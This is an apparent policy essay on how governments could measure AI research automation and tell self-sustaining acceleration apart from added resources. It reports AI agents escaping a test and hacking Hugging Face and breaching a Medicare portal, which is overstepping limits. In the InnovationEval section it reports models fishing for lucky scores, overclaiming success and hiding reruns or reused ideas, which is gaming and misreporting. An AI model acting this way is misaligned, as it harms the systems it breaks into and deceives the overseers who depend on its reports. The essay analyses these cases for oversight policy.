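### Briefings and testing agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with several leading developers for access to their models before release, according to EY. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

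Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days rather than 30. Fortune (2026) suggests that a longer window might have looked too burdensome for such a competitive industry. If time horizons double every four months, the 60-day cut amounts to about half a doubling. A bigger weakness is that the 30 days are tied to a planned release, so the government might never see a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. Such models matter most for AI research automation.

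Companies can also refuse. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI in September 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Three months later, the government said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". That may be true of most of them, but Parliament has no list of tested models to check the claim against. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked in January which companies had given early access, the minister declined to give a "running commentary". The White House was no more open about its own voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August but still had not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models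 remains hidden* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a further voluntary accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor could approve a company's safety controls without measuring how fast its research is progressing.

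Informal briefings let officials ask follow-up questions, and an engineer may say things that a lawyer would cut from a written report. At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, some people with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. But companies may select what they share to attract investment, and they often have little reason to collect the relevant data.

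A government that relies on companies to volunteer news may wait months for it, as Australia did. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Some of the delay may have come before OpenAI itself noticed the breach, and a reporting duty could not have shortened that part. Still, a government that waits three months to hear of a break-in to its own systems could easily wait longer to hear that a company's research had sped up, which harms nobody directly. Such a delay matters because time horizons that double every four months grow by about two-thirds in three months.

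### What the law requires

None of the main laws and codes on frontier AI requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI, or how much faster that research has become.

| Measure | Status | What developers provide | Data on AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, reports of serious incidents | Not required |
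| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the binding AI Act | Safety framework and a report on each model | Not required |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Not requested |
| US executive order of October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Not required |

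SB 53 comes closest to covering automated research. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A company worried about automated research could discuss it there, but it would be reporting a judgement about risk and could leave out all the numbers behind it. IFP confirms that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires any disclosure specific to automated research, or even useful proxies for it.

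Both state laws also require companies to disclose only serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IFP concludes that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. Under SB 53, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified either, because its effects were minor.

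The EU code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when assessing a model's risks. Because this concerns what the model could do, a company can address it without revealing how its own researchers use the model. Toner and colleagues add that the AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the Department of Commerce about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report their size and location. Under the earlier assumptions, Colossus 2 would pass that threshold in less than two days. Officials could have learned from such reports whether a training run used all of a site or a quarter of it, which satellite images can't show. Trump revoked the order on returning to office, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes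 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as an achievement. The legal basis for the reports, the Defense Production Act, still exists, and Toner and colleagues suggest that the government could use it again to require private disclosure.

Congress is considering several bills. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, explicitly covers automated research. According to IFP, it would require developers to report any model they use only internally if the model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can substantially speed up or automate AI research. The phrase "when unprompted" could exclude many cases, since researchers normally tell their agents what to do. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require incident reports within 72 hours and confidential summaries of the risks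 from internal use.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. In early December, members of Congress proposed two stronger measures, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Like a revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the administration in effect already does. If they are right, companies may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests.

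### A parliament asks for the full report

Legislators can ask for documents without waiting for a new law. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic, House Democrats sent one letter to OpenAI and one to Anthropic, with 51 signatures in total. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that the signatories wanted to know how the agents had escaped and how the companies had monitored them. As the minority party, the Democrats could not issue a subpoena on their own, so the companies could choose how fully to answer.

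The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since tried to get the redacted evidence on the pace of research in METR's report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full report. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, the company had until 4 December to provide it or justify each redaction. Commons committees can formally order people in Britain to hand over documents, but Byrne only made a request, and the House has few practical ways to punish a refusal.

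Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". White gave this as a general reason and did not address each redaction. White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and said that Anthropic continues to assess this trade-off.

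Byrne replied the same day. In this second letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case against publication, but argued that the report could still be shown to a committee in confidence. Byrne added that the committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Neither side had announced an outcome by 5 December.

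Byrne's argument is strong, because Anthropic had already shown the material to METR in confidence. But Anthropic has some reason to be warier of the committee, which has 11 members as well as staff. Parliamentary privilege would protect any member who read the report aloud in the Commons. The members would also need help to interpret it, since METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings. A sensible compromise would be for AISI's specialists to read the full version and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

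### Officials inside companies

IFP wants CAISI to place staff in the frontier companies, where they would learn about major research projects, internal models and attitudes to risk. An official working beside a research team could notice within days that people had stopped writing code themselves or that experiments were ready to run but waiting for chips, neither of which would be revealed by testing a model.

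This would require a much larger CAISI. IFP proposes 184 staff and at least $84 million a year, or about $457,000 per person. The annual total is less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day, so cost is a weak objection. Recruiting the staff would be harder than funding them, because AI companies pay far more than a government can for the skills they would need.

The officials might also start to think like their hosts, or hope to work for them. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic, and senior government advisers take jobs at AI companies too. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research.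 Rotating officials between companies would weaken such ties, but each official would then know several rivals' secrets.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can reveal things their managers would leave out of a briefing. But Toner and colleagues point out that most legal protection covers reports of illegal conduct. No law limits how fast a company may improve its models, so that protection would not cover an employee who reports that the pace of progress has tripled.

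SB 53 goes further and protects some employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, which leaves out most of the researchers who know best how fast AI is progressing. To be protected, covered staff must also take their concern to the authorities or to a responsible person within the company. A federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, has not passed. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection, statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting as gaps in the country's rules.

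A dispute at OpenAI shows what staff may fear. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

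Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true, since someone can break a real confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. SB 53 might not help them, because talking to METR, a private organisation, is not reporting to the authorities. Assessments like the one at Anthropic depend on staff speaking freely, so a few dismissals could make future interviews less informative, even at other companies.

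### Weighing what one insider says

People who come forward are not a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees think research is speeding up dangerously, and one in ten of them speaks to officials, compared with one in 100 of their colleagues. Officials would hear from ten worried people and nine others, and might conclude that about half the company was worried when only a tenth was.

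The same caution applies to a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed in July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. According to IFP, one of the claims behind the letter was that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, but the letter included no specific justification for it. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders hold this view, but they shouldn't be counted as 1,300 separate observations, because many signatories will have seen the same internal figures or heard the same talks.

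An honest insider can also mislead by generalising from one team. OpenAI's agents are much better at watching training runs than at writing the code that runs finished models, so two employees who described their own work accurately could give opposite impressions of the company.

Financial interests can also bias what insiders say. Staff often own shares, which may rise in value if investors believe that AI is accelerating its own progress. Someone who has left to start a rival may prefer people to think that the old employer has stalled. Fear of dismissal mostly keeps people quiet, so a lack of complaints from a company with strict rules is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

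Officials can reduce these problems by asking about things the person saw directly. For example, they can ask "When did your team first use this model?" rather than "How much faster is research going?", which is likely to produce a guess. The first question has a definite answer that colleagues in other teams can confirm. The answer would also show how long the company used the model before releasing it.

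### Espionage against foreign developers

IFP recommends that American agencies collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, company executives, leading researchers, the companies' computer systems, their IT suppliers and chip makers. It also proposes a single joint organisation, helped by private AI specialists, whose analysts could all see the raw intercepts and reports from human sources. The specialists would be useful because someone who has never trained a model would learn little from a stolen chart of training loss. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and a leak could expose the source.

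A genuine stolen document can still contain false claims. An executive who wants money or chips from Beijing may exaggerate the company's progress, and one who fears tighter controls may understate it. Companies may also plant false documents. IFP wants American agencies and AI companies to "mislead industrial espionage campaigns", and Chinese companies could do the same. False informants also fooled intelligence agencies in earlier decades.

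Physical evidence can expose some of these errors. If a source describes a training run on 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, analysts can look for a site with more than 200 megawatts of power and cooling. They can't use physical evidence to check a claim that AI now chooses which experiments to run. They would need several sources who have no contact with each other, and China's travel restrictions make researchers harder to meet. Their findings will probably stay classified, so legislators and the public will have to trust the agencies' judgement, much as METR's readers have to trust METR's.

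### Proposals for better access

IFP wants companies to publish much more about automated research, including the tasks they delegate to AI, how they divide their compute and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. But it would only require them to disclose information about risk, such as safety frameworks and incidents. If Congress followed this advice, companies could still withhold most of what a government needs to estimate the pace of AI progress.

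Toner and colleagues don't choose between voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Under one of their options, the government would receive detailed figures and the public general ones. They warn that strict disclosure requirements could make companies less forthcoming in informal conversations, because lawyers would control more of what staff share. They also warn that a fixed list of indicators could soon go out of date. This second problem is easier to solve, since an agency could revise the list each year without a new law.

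Trade secrets are the most serious objection, and the one Anthropic gave the Commons committee. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most of the general technical measures, so publishing them would reveal little. That is plausible for broad relationships between compute and capability, but less convincing for a company's latest methods or particular bottlenecks. IFP accepts that some breakthroughs should stay secret.

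Confidential reporting would protect trade secrets only if the government kept the reports secure. A file that combined the research plans of five frontier companies would be a prime target for foreign spies, and the Medicare breach showed that government systems are not always secure. Officials could read the most sensitive material on company premises and take away only their conclusions. They could also start with figures of little use to rivals, such as the date when staff first used each model, its score on a common index, and the share of compute that goes to research.

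## How can recursive self-improvement be told apart from progress bought with more resources?

A government that obtained those figures would still have to explain them, because a company with more chips and researchers should progress faster even if its AI systems do no research. It therefore helps to ask what would happen to the pace of progress if the company stopped adding chips and people. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI's contribution would keep the pace rising. If the pace would level off or fall, the acceleration still depends on adding resources, however much of the company's code AI writes.

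### A formula for research progress

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Without its constants, it is

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, reaching a given capability takes half the training compute |
| R | Research effort, which combines labour (people and AI agents) with compute for experiments |
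| λ | How much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises |

If research effort stays constant, efficiency improves more and more slowly, because A^β keeps growing. To hold the growth rate steady, effort has to grow fast enough to cancel the rising difficulty:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. During steady progress, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so analysts can estimate this ratio from past data. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1.

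AI adds a feedback loop, because better methods produce more capable models, which can do more research. Suppose that each 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by s%, with staff and chips fixed. R then grows in proportion to A^s, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λs − β). The growth rate rises with A only if λs is greater than β, which is the same as

r × s > 1

Below 1, AI still makes research faster than it would otherwise be, but the pace fades unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

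If AI did all the research, doubling efficiency would roughly double the research effort that the same chips could supply. That makes s about 1, so whether progress speeds up depends on r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would then raise the pace by 12% to 39%. By the paper's calculation, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared. But the estimates are very uncertain, and if r were 0.7, each doubling would lower the pace by 26%.

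*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, also concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Its sequel, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, adds assumptions that determine how far an explosion would go. These include the initial speed-up when a company puts automated researchers to work, and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, since they may duplicate each other's efforts. The model also includes a limit to how efficient software can become, so an explosion in it eventually ends even if r starts well above 1.

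### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the condition. They take r to be about 1 and split s into how much capability rises with efficiency and how much research effort rises with capability. The first part is 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute. The loop is self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if the new model had made the company's research 15% more productive.

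The measured gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model released alongside Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and, based on a March estimate by Anthropic's staff, a fourfold benefit by the time Opus 4.8 did. That is a gain of ln 4 / 16, or about 9%, per point. They think fourfold is probably too high, and the estimate was for a different model, Mythos Preview. But the gain per point has probably been rising, so an average over 16 points understates the latest gain.

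The conclusion also depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while effort triples, r is ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But effort may also have grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

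So the public data aren't enough to tell which side of the threshold the companies are on. To find out, a government would need a company's own estimate of its growth in efficiency, and a breakdown of its research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share spent on running AI agents.

### Waiting for experiments

The formula treats research effort as one quantity, but labour may be a poor substitute for compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would still need compute to test their ideas, and running them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

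*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is high, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more labour, for example by choosing its experiments better. If σ is zero, extra labour without extra chips achieves nothing. In the paper's baseline model, labour and compute were estimated to be strong substitutes. In an alternative model, which allows for experiments getting larger as frontier training runs do, σ was estimated at about zero.

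The disagreement is over whether small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, which companies could check. If they do, researchers can test many ideas using few chips; otherwise, every serious idea needs a large share of the company's chips. Time is a separate limit because a training run can take three months or more, though developers can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model.

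### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and asks how much faster its researchers must be working.

If training compute grows no faster than before, any speed-up in the growth of effective compute has to come from better methods, which raise efficiency. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, their growth rates in natural logarithms are 1.50 and 1.10, which add up to 2.60. Doubling that total to 5.20 while compute stays at 1.50 requires efficiency growth of 3.70, about 3.4 times its old rate. If efficiency was already growing tenfold a year, it only has to grow 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

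The next step is from efficiency to labour. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that gives each input a fixed weight:

rate of efficiency gains = labour^w × compute^(1 − w)

If experiment compute is unchanged, the speed-up in labour equals the speed-up in efficiency gains raised to the power 1/w, where w is the weight on labour and 1 − w is the weight on compute. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so w is 1/2, and a speed-up of 2 to 3 times in efficiency gains implies a speed-up of 4 to 9 times in labour.

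| Weight of labour (w) | Labour speed-up if efficiency gains come twice as fast | Labour speed-up if they come three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8× | 5.2× |
| 1/2 (Cotra's assumption) | 4× | 9× |
| 1/3 | 8× | 27× |
| 1/5 | 32× | 243× |

Spending data could help governments choose the weight. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would imply a labour speed-up of 8 to 27 times. But labour's share should also include the cost of running AI agents, which outsiders don't know. The last row is hard to believe, so if a company's accounts implied a weight as low as 1/5, that would be a good reason to doubt that AI labour had doubled its progress.

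Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is twice as fast, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, but the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace, so Cotra raises the estimate of today's labour speed-up to about ten. That is close to the roughly 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, though a weight of 1/3 would have fitted the polls less well. The estimate also depends on how much progress has sped up, which is uncertain. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR would not have found surprising, the same calculation with threefold efficiency growth and equal weights would give a labour speed-up of about three.

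Cotra's tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Ten times as many agents would achieve less than that, because they would get in each other's way.

The Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative model were right, no increase in labour could have doubled Anthropic's progress without more experiment compute. So if METR is right about the doubling and its cause, either the alternative model is wrong for Anthropic or the company's experiment compute grew faster too.

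Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't establish that the acceleration will compound. The pace can double while r × s is still below 1, in which case the benefit from AI is real but will fade without more inputs.

### Four models of automation

At a workshop held by Toner and colleagues, experts repeatedly misunderstood each other because they imagined automation working in different ways. The paper by Toner and colleagues describes four models of how it could work. The observable signs in the table come only partly from that paper.

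| Model | What happens | What an analyst should see |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more and more of the work, and each gain helps it to take over the rest | The pace keeps rising with staff and chips fixed, and people's part in research shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the work, but improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them | AI's share of the work rises while capability levels off |
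| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some activities and can't do others | The pace settles at a higher level, and work piles up in front of the same few human tasks |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | The pace may be very fast, but researchers stay busy with tasks that barely existed a year earlier |

Amdahl's law, from computer science, implies that even if AI does its share of the research instantly, people still need their usual time for the rest. Making the AI better then won't speed up the research further until it can do some of that remaining work.

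Early data may look the same under this model as in an explosion. Suppose AI never does more than 60% of the work. People still need 40% of the usual time, so the speed-up never passes 2.5 times. If AI instead goes on to do 90% and then 99% of the work, the speed-up reaches 10 times and then 100 times. In both cases, work goes twice as fast once AI does half of it, so an analyst who saw only that doubling couldn't tell which case it was.

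Toner and colleagues found a deeper problem. People who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away unwelcome evidence. In 2025, the slow camp could point out that the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, and the fast camp could answer that the models only needed better software tools. If AI took over a growing share of tasks, the fast camp could say that this would speed up the automation of the rest. The slow camp could answer that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI was just reaching the next obstacle sooner.

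In *Underdetermination at the frontier*, the blogger elsiejang1 compares this to two cases in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but it did not exist, and the fault was in Newton's theory. Both explanations were reasonable when Le Verrier made them. Astronomers could wait decades for the answer, but a government may have to decide before anyone knows whether a bottleneck is temporary.

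Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may have known more, or they may have chosen their employers because they already believed in rapid progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers recruited ten of them through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample can't show what the whole field thinks.

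### Can AI make a discovery by itself?

A test by Epoch AI provides some of the best evidence that AI research is still far from fully automated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

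Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gains. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of them, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains made by violating the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention them in its write-up. A company that relied on such reports would need researchers to check them, so counting the projects that agents say they have finished would overstate how much of the work is automated.

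Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. This suggests that agents have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

The test is harsh in that Owen and Bye chose an invention they already knew had worked, while most human attempts to invent a training method probably fail. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same chip time. The test also covers just one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result is strong evidence that AI can't yet replace a good research team, but much weaker evidence against METR's doubling, which came mainly from AI helping people.

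A second test had a similar outcome. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, reports that Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One asked for a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other for a fault detector for a type of neural network. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's versions, giving one paper one point out of six and the other two.

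The agent was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments within days without getting stuck, and it caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and judged its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing credit unused, so more chips would not have helped. Some experts think software with tighter controls would fix some of these problems. The researchers may also have been biased towards their own solutions, although they were better placed than most reviewers to spot a bad one.

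### Checkable and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a more general "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

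In AI research, a program can measure whether new code trains a model faster, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction will be worth two years of work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

In *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) find the same pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People made deep contributions, such as a new optimiser called Muon that cut training time by 21%. According to the contest's records, AI systems helped with four recent improvements. In the apple-picking model, AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then meets diminishing returns.

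AI progress could still accelerate despite a large gap between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" version in which AI gets rapidly better at the skills that improve algorithms, but not at most other useful work. An index of checkable tasks would then rise quickly while businesses noticed little change. To detect this, a government would have to measure open-ended work separately, for example by asking experts to grade whole research projects, as Kapoor and colleagues did.

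### A step or a continuing rise

One way to tell the explanations apart is to watch whether progress keeps accelerating. A new method can raise the pace once, after which it holds steady. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, for example, the frontier of Epoch AI's index rose faster than before, but in a straight line. A self-sustaining loop should make the line curve upwards, even if the company adds no chips or staff.

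An acceleration in AI progress takes time to detect. Suppose a company's models are gaining 29 points a year, the recent rate that dprkay read from METR's chart for Anthropic. If the rate stays constant, they gain 14.5 points in six months and 29 in a year. If it doubles over the year, they gain 17.3 and 42. The difference at six months is under three points, while Epoch AI's 90% intervals for single models are often three to five points wide. After a year the difference is 13 points, which would be hard to miss.

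A loop can also run for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training has two stages that each cost 1 unit, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved stage became free, the total would only halve. An analyst who learned which parts of training AI had improved could estimate how much more improvement was possible.

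### Subtracting what the company bought

A second test removes the effect of extra resources. An analyst subtracts the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute to get the growth in efficiency, then compares that with the growth in staff and experiment compute. If efficiency grew faster than before but staff and experiment compute did not, AI labour becomes a more likely explanation, although a lucky discovery or better data could have the same effect.

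This can go wrong when new methods only work well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. If the company doubles T to 20 and A stays the same, capability rises to 400. An analyst who used the ordinary formula, A × T, would expect capability to double and would attribute the second doubling to better methods, although the company had only bought chips.

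Buying chips can also be part of self-improvement. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration too. It is slower because it requires building data centres, and governments can track it with the methods for counting chips. At present investors fund much of the companies' spending, so the loop partly depends on what investors expect.

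### Comparing teams

The most direct evidence would come from giving a new model to some research teams and withholding it from others. If the model scored three points higher than the previous one, the teams with it would have to get almost 60% more research done than the teams without it to meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, and an effect that large should be detectable. If the model scored only one point higher, the threshold would be just 15%, a difference that could easily be hidden by ordinary variation between teams.

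Another proposal is to give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute to learn whether one can replace the other. This would be expensive, though a company could vary the number of AI agents instead of moving people. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence on their own, but if managers said that more researchers would be useless without more chips, that would at least point to a specific bottleneck.

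### Could Anthropic's 14-day wait serve as an experiment?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei called this an experiment, but it is a seriously flawed measure of how much AI speeds up research if all the capabilities teams wait together, because there is then no comparison group.

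Anthropic could still compare each team's work before and after the team gets the model. But at 29 points a year, two weeks of progress is about 1.1 points. If the new model made progress 20% faster, it would add about a fifth of a point in that time, far too little to see in an index. Narrower measures, such as how long a team takes to set up an experiment, could show a change sooner. Researchers might also save up suitable tasks until the model arrives, which would make its benefit look too large.

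A staggered start would be much more informative. For each new model, Anthropic could randomly choose half of its teams to get access on day 14 and give the rest access on day 28. It would have to set each team's share of chips in advance, because teams with the new model might otherwise take chips from the others, making the model's benefit look larger than it is. Improvements to shared code would make the benefit look smaller than it is, because the teams still waiting would gain from them too.

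Anthropic could also test whether AI labour can replace the compute used for experiments by giving some teams in each half of the trial extra chips. If the new model helped only the teams with extra chips, a government could expect limits on chip supplies to restrain automated research. If it helped the other teams just as much, such limits would have far less effect.

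## What do past estimates of secret weapons programmes teach?

Analysts will often have to judge a rival's AI progress from fragmentary evidence, because governments can't run randomised trials inside foreign laboratories. Intelligence agencies did this for decades with secret weapons programmes, and anyone can now compare many of their declassified estimates with what was true. Historians mostly study estimates that failed badly or mattered a great deal, so the famous cases help show how such estimates go wrong, but not how often.

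### Counting uranium

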